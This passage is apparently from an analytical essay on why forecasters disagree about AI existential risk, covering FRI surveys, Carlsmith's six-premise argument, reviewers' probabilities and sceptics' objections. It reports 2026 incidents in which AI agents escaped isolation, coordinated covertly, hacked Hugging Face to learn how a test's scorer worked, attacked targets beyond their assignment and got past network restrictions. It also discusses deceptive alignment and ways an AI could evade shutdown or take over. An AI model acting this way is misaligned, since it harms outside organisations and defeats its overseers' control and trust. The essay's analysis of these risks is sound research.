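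These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and heard only from those whose projects had been published or were close to completion, so the sample leaves out the collaborations that broke down. They also relied on the scholars' memories and did not measure beliefs before and after the projects. No scholar said the results had favoured the other side, and five said their opponents had not changed their views enough. A neutral arbiter who had overseen several projects could not recall anyone changing their mind entirely.

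As a rough comparison, 11 of the 22 participants in FRI's study ended with estimates closer to the other side's, six of them concerned and five sceptical. Excluding the three who gave political reasons leaves eight, or 36 per cent. The resemblance to 34 per cent is partly luck, because the scholars were describing beliefs in general, while FRI recorded exact probabilities, in which even a tiny change counts. Still, the comparison suggests that the participants in the AI debate were not unusually stubborn. It is more striking that they started so far apart and moved so little relative to that distance.

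FRI's participants also had less evidence to work with. Most of the scholars had designed a study with their opponents, agreed beforehand on what would count as a good test, and then had to interpret the same data. In some cases they discovered that their earlier results had conflicted because of a particular choice of method. FRI's participants could agree on which findings would matter, but in the spring of 2023 most of those findings were still years away.

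## Whether events have changed minds that arguments did not

In 2023 the sceptics in FRI's study said that theoretical arguments for AI risk did not persuade them but that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. Some of the events in their forecasts have now nearly happened, so we can begin to check what they said against what followed.

### What an evaluator would have to find

The question about METR's tests had promised to bring the two sides closest together. For the answer to be yes, METR or a project with similar aims has to conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models can do three things:

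1. devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, meaning detailed plans they could carry out without direct human help;
2. acquire the physical or digital resources they need to operate and replicate;
3. avoid deactivation "in the wild", meaning that they successfully resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

The evidence has to come from real-world conditions or from tests that closely simulate them. Each evaluator sets its own standard for what counts as effective, and if evaluators disagree, a panel of experts works out what most of them believe. Under the wording, which Rosenberg and colleagues give in full, a model only needs a good plan for replication but has to succeed at avoiding shutdown, so the requirements are uneven. It is also odd to accept a simulation as proof of an ability defined as working outside a controlled environment.

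The median sceptic gave a 1 per cent chance to the demonstration that sceptics found most relevant. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The median concerned participant's estimate would then be 25 per cent, which in odds is still 33 times as high, so most of the disagreement would remain.

The same numbers show why a sceptic would learn little if evaluators found nothing. Suppose AI really is going to cause a catastrophe this century. By the median sceptic's figures, the chance that an evaluator would find the three abilities by 2030 is then

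0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 0.001 = 0.1,

or 10 per cent. Even in a doomed world, the sceptic expects the tests to come up empty nine times out of ten. (The medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough portrait.)

One sceptic argued that even finding these abilities in models might not point to disaster. The models might barely have the abilities, never use them outside a test, harm nobody, or be unable to improve themselves, and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. This was the only sceptic who thought the abilities were unlikely to be dangerous.

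### The incidents of 2026

UK AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) separately tested the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. UK AISI concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. They struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running. Models have improved a great deal since, so this result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

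The most serious incident since then happened outside any planned test of replication. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's scorer worked.

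The attack counts against a common reason for confidence, that people will catch bad behaviour during testing. Many of the AI researchers whom Gates interviewed in 2022 expected this. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

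But the attack doesn't satisfy METR's three conditions. The agents gained access that nobody had given them, which bears on the second condition. Breaking into a company doesn't show that they could make a working copy of themselves there, though, and METR's main findings were about how the agents behaved and cooperated, not whether they could survive a determined attempt to switch them off.

Other findings from 2026 are similar. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package written by one model had run on 15 systems. Spreading a small program is much easier than spreading the model that wrote it. In September, The Next Web reported that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release and with some safeguards switched off. The model completed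 an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. This shows a growing ability, and perhaps a growing tendency, to exceed instructions, but it isn't evidence about replication or shutdown.

### How the other cruxes have fared

METR's question was one of more than thirty. The table gives the median answers to five of them, in per cent, alongside the position in October 2026.

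| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Sceptics' catastrophe estimate if it happens | If it doesn't | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds the three abilities | 25 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | Not on the evidence above |
| Developer tries to disable its own power-seeking AI | 30 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | Arguable |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger | 5 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.10 | No such pair |
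| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Possible |
| Median tournament superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | Due in 2030 |

The second question came closest to describing the July attack. The answer is yes only if a developer tries to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million to develop, after the system shows power-seeking behaviour such as hacking on its own initiative. The agents were taking part in a hacking test, so someone could argue that they had been told to hack, though not to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI moved to contain them, and a judge would have to decide whether that counts as disabling the system.

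If the judge says yes, a sceptic who watched the July attack and stayed well below 1 per cent is still being consistent. The sceptics had asked for demonstrations, but the median sceptic had also said in advance that such an event would put the risk at only 0.20 per cent, rather than 0.12.

A yes would also count in favour of the concerned participants' understanding of how AI systems behave, because they had given the event a 30 per cent chance, six times the sceptics' figure. Their forecasts of extinction, however, depend on many other things.

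The mathematics question shows how little a spectacular achievement can change how likely people think catastrophe is. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the listed problems. If the result solves that problem and survives checking, AI will have done something the median sceptic thought had a one-in-five chance of happening by 2030. The sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would hardly change, and the median concerned participant's estimate would be slightly lower than if it had not happened, at 20 per cent rather than about 24.

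All these conditional forecasts need some caution, because people are not very good at predicting what will change their minds. Several concerned participants became more hopeful in 2023 because governments were paying attention, although the group had not expected new policies to move them much. After ten minutes on the question about the two disasters, the median concerned participant said the disasters would put the risk at 37 per cent. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17 per cent, lower than if the disasters did not happen. One explanation is that the participants had begun to think about how strongly people would react.

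### Which forecasts of AI progress were right

The forecasters' record on AI progress offers another way to check their judgement. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, out of 172, that by then had answers. Four were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI did better than most participants had expected. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that occurred, in per cent:

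| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the four results together about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The true ratio is much smaller, because multiplying assumes the results were independent, and a general speed-up in AI would produce all four. The Olympiad result alone gives a ratio of 3.7.

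Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' forecast was higher. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

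The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean clearly towards either side. This is weak evidence for both camps, since there were only 38 questions and most had nothing to do with AI.

A sceptic who underestimated the speed of AI progress has a reason to reconsider. Some sceptics in the 2023 study thought AI might become dangerous only after 2100, because it would take a long time to develop, then to go wrong, and then to overcome human resistance. If AI is developed decades sooner than they expected, there is more time for the other two stages before 2100. How much they should raise their estimates of the risk by that date depends on how heavily they had relied on the delay.

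### Whether opinion has moved

The best recent evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly questions a panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, it asked them how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. It asked the same question in April and May 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

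This design is better than comparing two separate polls because new participants cannot account for the change. The shift is still small. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15 per cent went up and 11 per cent went down by more than a point.

Superforecasters now expect AI to progress at least as fast as experts do. The panel forecast when an AI would complete, with a success rate of 80 per cent, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were cautious about AI progress, and that caution has largely gone. The panel may contain different superforecasters, however, so the same individuals have not necessarily changed their views.

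However, a bigger impact can be a positive one. In the same survey, 69.8 per cent of superforecasters and 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42.0 per cent of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about harm in its next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and was reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. The public, the most pessimistic group about AI's overall effect, was thus the least inclined to expect a disaster of this kind. A poll showing that people dislike AI, or expect it to make life worse, is therefore a poor measure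 of whether they accept the alignment argument.

The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. In the 2022 tournament the median AI expert had put the chance of a catastrophe of the same size at 12 per cent. There is no sign here that experts have become more alarmed, though the lower estimates may reflect differences in how FRI recruited the two groups.

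Events can raise a person's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe without changing their views about how AI would cause one. Suppose someone accepts the two figures above and gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and slow progress an 80 per cent chance. Their overall estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent. If they raise the chance of rapid progress to 40 per cent after seeing new models, their overall estimate rises to 5.2 per cent, even though they may find the alignment argument no more convincing than before.

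The Forecasting Research Institute summarises only the experts' answers to this question, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters would now change the 0.38 per cent chance of extinction they gave in 2022. Its survey also closed a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so these figures can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

They also don't show what caused the earlier changes. People who raised their forecasts between 2025 and 2026 had seen more capable models, but they had also read much more news about AI. The public changed its forecasts less than the superforecasters did, which hints that headlines may not have been the main cause, although superforecasters probably follow the news more closely. Asking the same panelists again, and recording which events they had heard of and what they concluded from them, would help separate the two explanations.

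### Hinton and Bengio

Two of the best-known changes of mind, those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, happened in 2023. They had done much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, and neither came to the question through the alignment community.

Hinton left Google that May and explained himself in several interviews. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. One reason he gave *MIT Technology Review* was that large language models have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, so perhaps its way of learning was better than ours. He added that copies of a digital model can share what each learns. Hinton combined this with a version of the instrumental convergence argument, that a system able to set its own subgoals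 would soon discover that gaining more control helps with almost any goal.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take only a few years or decades. He had known about the arguments for danger before ChatGPT's release. His 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might do great harm.

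In both cases, new capabilities seem to have made an existing argument urgent. GPT-4 removed a reason for leaving the problem to later generations, though it did not show that AI systems would seek power. The two men then gave more weight to arguments that had been available for years. This would also explain why the same arguments persuaded so few researchers in 2022, when many still thought such machines were far off or impossible.

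Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave these accounts themselves, after the fact, and both men became famous examples because they changed their minds. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with them. He has seen the same progress and remains a sceptic.

### Sceptics who have seen the same events

LeCun's main reason is that he still considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. Someone can hold this view and accept every fact about the July attack, because agents don't need human-level intelligence to break into a company. The underestimates in the 2022 tournament are some evidence against a limit soon, although a technology can advance faster than predicted for years and then stall. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), argues that one important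 kind of progress has already stalled, because he sees little improvement in OpenAI's models' performance on the company's real research tasks.

Some forecasters on FRI's panel gave a different reason. They expected smaller disasters to make governments impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. OpenAI's behaviour after July gives them some support, since the company paused part of its training for two weeks and later shelved the planned release of a newer model. But this response did not prevent another escape. In September, as the Press Trust of India reported, another OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

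The incidents support some premises of the central argument more than others. They are strong evidence that companies are building systems that pursue goals over many steps, and good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably keep those goals within the limits they intend. Breaking into another company to learn how a test's scorer works also resembles instrumental convergence, because the agents sought access as a means to something else. But the incidents fall far short of showing that such systems will gain enough power to control the future. The agents attacked one company for three days, and their developer was still able to contain them. A sceptic whose doubts were always about that last step, such as how an AI would defeat all of humanity, has seen little in 2026 that addresses them.

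## Looking for faults in the arguments themselves

A sceptic who thinks powerful AI will never exist and one who thinks people will always be able to stop it may both put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent. A researcher can find where they disagree by splitting the argument into premises and asking both how likely each premise is.

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a version of the argument that suits this method. His talk on the same subject came last in Gates and Burns's study of AI researchers.

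### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers whether AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each of his premises assumes that the earlier ones are true. Slightly simplified, and with the probability he gave each, they are:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. (65 per cent)
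2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems. (80 per cent)
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. (40 per cent)
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65 per cent)
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (40 per cent)
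6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. (95 per cent)

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or 5 per cent. Carlsmith calls this figure highly unstable. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10.

The third premise is the hardest to interpret because it compares two difficulties. Someone can think aligning AI is very hard and still reject the premise if they expect badly aligned systems to look too dangerous to sell. The premise also combines two claims that *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats separately: that capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that they will seek power to achieve those goals. If someone gives Carlsmith's premise a low probability,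 we can't tell which of these claims they doubt.

### Who rejects which premise

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to assess a draft of Carlsmith's report, and his *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects their probabilities and main objections. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the report's premises to superforecasters, who answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and gave final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* All figures are in per cent.

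| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Great damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
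| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Two reviewers' answers do not fit the table. Nate Soares of MIRI preferred broader premises, and his estimate was more than 77 per cent. An anonymous computer scientist gave some ambiguous answers and an estimate of less than 0.001 per cent.

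The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did: their medians multiply to 42 per cent, and his estimates to 21. They found the last three much less likely, at 0.5 per cent to his 25. They expected people to build systems that are capable of seeking power and hard to align, but they did not expect those systems to succeed in gaining it. Many of the academics and engineers in Field's survey held a similar view. Another essay on why AI systems might seek power would cover a point these forecasters already think fairly likely.

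The biggest difference is on the fifth premise, to which the superforecasters gave 5 per cent and Carlsmith gave 40. If they adopted his figure for that premise alone, the product of their medians would rise from 0.2 to 1.7 per cent. Evidence about AI training would not settle the difference on the last premise. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics, since a person who thinks AI systems might run the world well can accept that they will disempower humanity but deny that this is a catastrophe.

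The reviewers reject different premises. David Wallace gave the first only 10 per cent, but if he fully accepted it, his other answers would put the risk at 17 per cent, more than twice the figure Carlsmith's other answers would give. Wallace's overall figure was low because he thought powerful AI was probably far away. Leopold Aschenbrenner also doubted that it would come soon, although he later wrote the near-future scenario that Field gave to some participants. David Thorstad's figure depends on his very low answers for the third and fifth premises. If Carlsmith's answers replaced those two, Thorstad's figure would be 0.7 per cent, about 30,000 times higher.

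Open Philanthropy chose this small group of reviewers, so an average of their answers would mean little. They may also disagree partly because they read the premises differently. Ben Garfinkel distrusted the argument's reliance on AI systems having "objectives", and Thorstad wanted a clearer account of what counts as planning. But even rough figures help show where particular reviewers disagree. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel differ most on whether alignment is hard, while Wallace and the anonymous engineer would first have to discuss whether such systems are coming at all.

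### What multiplication can hide

If six steps each have a probability of 80 per cent, multiplying them gives 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the result is 53 per cent. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticises an optimistic blogger for reaching a low estimate by multiplying the probabilities of five such stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy.

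The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky's example of Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. Yudkowsky suspects that when estimating the later stages, Silver was still picturing the weak candidate he had in mind at the start. A candidate who had won every contest up to March would have been much stronger.

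A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that controlling AI is hard, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 95 per cent chance, and an even chance that it is easy, in which case each has a 65 per cent chance. Before anything happens, each step has a probability of 80 per cent. But the probability of all six is

0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.41,

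and not 0.26. By the time five steps have gone wrong, control is probably hard, and the sixth has a probability of 91 per cent. Someone who still gives it 80 has failed to learn from the first five.

Carlsmith words each premise so that it assumes the earlier ones are true, but he acknowledges that people may find it hard to imagine this and adjust their estimates enough. He also acknowledges that the number of premises can affect the answer. If people are reluctant to give any claim more than 90 per cent, an author can lower their final estimate by splitting the argument into more premises. For example, ten premises at 90 per cent each give a combined probability of about 35 per cent.

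One check is to ask for the overall probability directly and compare it with the product. Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 per cent, but he put the risk at 65 per cent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 per cent, but their direct answer was 1 per cent. In both cases the direct answer was higher, as Yudkowsky would predict. The superforecasters' gap is weak evidence, though, because multiplying medians can produce such a gap even when each forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions with 90 and 20 per cent, 20 and 90 per cent, and 20 and 20 per cent. The median for each question is 20 per cent, so the medians multiply to 4 per cent, but two of the three forecasters have answers that multiply to 18 per cent.

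Carlsmith also shortened the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He puts little weight on this test because he was already used to thinking in terms of his original six premises.

Another problem is that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises is false. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for this. One of his examples is a system that escapes into use without anyone deciding to deploy it. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, shows that this possibility deserves attention.

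Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that humanity has to follow a narrow course to avoid them. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 per cent. On this view, the probabilities to multiply are those of the steps needed for survival rather than those needed for ruin. If six things must go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, humanity's chance of survival is about 26 per cent.

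But this version can go wrong in the same way. As *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out, listing many routes to an outcome makes it seem too probable if we overestimate the chance of each. A list of things that must go right for humanity is also a list of ways to fail, and its items are no more independent than Carlsmith's, because a government that responds well to one danger will probably respond well to the next.

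Judging the claim as a whole is no safer. Carlsmith, replying to a critic in a forum thread about his draft, argues that people who don't divide a claim may overlook how many things it requires. Another commenter on the draft points out that a 5 per cent risk means being about 95 per cent confident that no such disaster will happen, and considers that far too confident. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, also calls the 5 per cent figure much too low. Neither remark shows which premise has the wrong number.

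To measure the effect of framing, a researcher could randomly assign people to see the steps to catastrophe, the steps to safety, or only the conclusion, then compare their overall estimates. The existing figures suggest that framing distorts estimates by a factor of perhaps two to five, which is enough to turn Carlsmith's 5 per cent into 10 or 25. That is far too small to explain why Kokotajlo's estimate is about three million times Thorstad's, a gap that comes mostly from disagreement about the premises.

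### Harmless or weak goals

Many sceptics doubt that training will produce dangerous goals. Katja Grace, who also helped write AI Impacts' list of arguments, argued in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an AI system could be very useful without pursuing goals single-mindedly, and that goals slightly different from ours might not lead to disaster. In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky, objected to comparing AI training to human evolution. Evolution produced humans who don't care about spreading their genes, but Pope argued that developers influence what a system learns much more directly than evolution influenced what people value.

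Garfinkel had made related objections in his review. He was sceptical of the comparison with evolution and thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Carlsmith partly agrees. He notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. He also thinks that penalising visible power-seeking during training might do a lot to prevent it. This is one reason he puts the probability of the third premise in his own argument at only 40 per cent.

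The main reply is that bad goals may not be visible. Developers choose between systems by how they behave, and a system with bad goals might behave well until it had been deployed. Carlsmith thinks this kind of deception is possible but requires fairly specific conditions, because the system must care about what happens after deployment, expect to gain enough from the deception, and escape detection. He adds that a system with bad goals could be deployed without deceiving anyone. A company may misjudge a profitable system, or release it knowing the risk because its competitors will release theirs.

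The attack on Hugging Face has weakened the claim that useful AI will have hardly any goals. It also counts against Wallace's suspicion, in his review, that learning to build such systems would go together with understanding their motivations, since OpenAI built these agents without knowing they would carry out the attack.

The claim that AI systems will have limited goals has held up better. The agents' interest in a test's scorer is far from a lasting ambition to control anything. A supporter of the alignment argument can answer that a narrow goal was enough to cause a break-in, and that more capable agents would do more in pursuit of equally narrow goals. A sceptic can reply that the goal ended with the test. Evidence of whether systems keep aims from one task to the next, and whether those aims survive further training, would help decide between them.

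### Gradual progress

In some versions of the argument, an intelligence explosion leaves people no time to respond. The mathematician I. J. Good put forward the idea of such an explosion in 1965, and Thorstad criticises it at length in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his arguments is that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, so a machine twice as good at research may not improve itself twice as fast. Shortages of chips or energy could slow it further.

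This is a serious objection to a sudden explosion, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require one. His six premises don't include self-improvement or a single system that outpaces the rest. Speed affects his estimate indirectly, because slow progress lets people see small failures and correct the causes. He still thinks correction could fail, because safer systems may cost more or perform worse, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage, and because a system with long-term goals may wait years for a good opportunity.

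The speed of AI progress since 2022 has surprised both superforecasters and experts, which weakens the objection that dangerous systems must be many decades away. It is much weaker evidence against Thorstad's point, because companies have also used far more money and computing power, and progress can be fast even if each improvement is harder than the last. Progress that kept accelerating after spending on people and chips had levelled off would be evidence for an intelligence explosion.

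### Institutions and chances to intervene

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the case for gradual change to society as well as to the technology. They argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because firms, professions and governments are slow to reorganise around a new technology. People would keep much of the control over what AI is allowed to do and would have time to learn from accidents.

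Carlsmith offers some support for this. He points out that accidents turned several countries away from nuclear power, that people have avoided cloning humans, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. He also thinks AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure and still be stopped. The trillion dollars of damage in his fourth premise equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the disempowerment of humanity.

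Slow adoption outside AI companies doesn't protect against a system inside one, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A hospital may take ten years to trust an AI with its patients, while the developer gives its newest agents computing power and difficult tasks within days of training them. Most of the 2026 incidents occurred in tests and training, before customers' caution could have any effect. But an AI that took control of the world would have to deal with slow-moving institutions, whether or not they had adopted it, so their objection is stronger against the fifth premise than against the fourth.

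Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, assess a closely related objection, which they call the checkpoints argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version when he answered the threat of an all-powerful malevolent computer with the advice "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors give a longer version, arguing that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and so would have reason to preserve humanity. They add that it could do without people only after humanity had automated the whole economy, and that people could stop at any point on the way.

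Swoboda and colleagues distinguish checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those afterwards, and consider the later ones nearly worthless. By definition, a superintelligence plans and persuades far better than people, so it could earn money, break into weapons systems, and hide copies of itself before anybody tried to switch it off. They find the earlier checkpoints more promising but doubt that people would recognise the dangerous system in time or agree to stop. As evidence, they note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

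Their reply about the later checkpoints is valid, but it takes the superintelligence for granted. Many sceptics expect a long period in which AI systems can do damage but can still be stopped, and the definition doesn't rule that out. Soares, in his review of Carlsmith, argued that only a narrow range of abilities would let an AI cause a major disaster that people could still correct. If he is right, there will be few useful warnings, though there may be many if the range is wide.

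Events in 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI paused training and shelved a release, which shows that developers do sometimes stop, so the evidence from 2023 is out of date. But the company was slow to recognise an attack by its own agents, which supports Swoboda and colleagues' doubts about whether people would notice the danger in time.

Swoboda and colleagues examine two other popular arguments, neither of which challenges Carlsmith's premises. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. They find little evidence of this, and a danger can be real even if discussing it is distracting. The other is that AI threatens humanity only through human recklessness or malice, so people should work on those. They reply that if every careless decision counts as recklessness, the claim becomes trivially true and leaves open whether preventing the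 worst mistakes requires studying how AI might take over.

### Objections from sceptical effective altruists

For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 effective altruists who thought the risk was implausible or that their movement gave it too much attention. They had more exposure to the arguments than most outsiders, but about 60 per cent had spent less than 50 hours on the subject. Trötzmüller recruited them through online groups and did not count how often each objection came up, so the interviews don't show how common each view is among sceptics.

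He thought some of their arguments were well reasoned and that others had convincing published replies which the interviewees had never come across. Several do have good replies:

- One interviewee expected a superintelligent AI to think about morality and understand the value of life. Carlsmith's counterexample is an AI that someone has programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and it would not come to see that it should try to win.
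- Others thought an AI could do little without a body. Carlsmith lists ways it could get people to act for it, including payment, persuasion and blackmail.
- Another argued that humans are powerful because millions of them cooperate, which a single AI could not match. But an AI can run as many copies, and Carlsmith expects the copies to share information better than people do.

Even here, part of the objection often still holds. The interviewee who was asked about hiring people online answered that somebody would notice. Carlsmith also concedes that intelligence and good values might tend to go together in practice, even though it is possible in principle to have one without the other. Another interviewee suggested that an AI that learned from human writing might absorb some human morality, and the chess example does not rule that out.

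Newer AI systems have resolved some objections that arguments had not. Several interviewees thought researchers would have to understand the human brain before they could make much progress. Others were sure that people would use AI only as a tool and review each solution before carrying it out. One could not see why anybody would let an AI both devise and carry out a plan, but companies now sell agents to do that. Another asked for concrete examples of AI going wrong. There are now plenty, although none is close in severity to an AI destroying a city, the only thing that would convince one sceptic.

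The remaining objections are mostly about power. Some interviewees argued that the world is too unpredictable for even a superb planner to control. Others doubted that an AI could secretly gather enough money, chips and electricity to defeat organisations that would resist it. Carlsmith treats these as real constraints, which helps explain why he gives the fifth premise only 40 per cent. The superforecasters gave it 5 per cent for similar reasons. Nobody has yet shown how much extra intelligence helps against opponents with far more resources, and the answer probably depends on details such as how much of the economy machines already run.

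Some objections are about whether working on the problem would help, rather than whether the danger exists. One interviewee would take the danger seriously only if there were a point of no return that people could not detect in advance, humanity had not already passed it, action now could make a difference, and people could work out which action to take. A person could reject the last two conditions and still expect a catastrophe. Similarly, some interviewees were sceptical because they thought alignment was impossible, which is no reason to think AI is safe.

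A commenter, Denise Melchin, suggested that interviewing people with more exposure would have been a better way to find good objections. That seems right, and Carlsmith's reviewers are closer to that group. Their objections overlap with the ones that hold up here. Thorstad doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent, and Levinstein wanted more attention to humans' advantages other than intelligence.

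### Whether the argument has shifted

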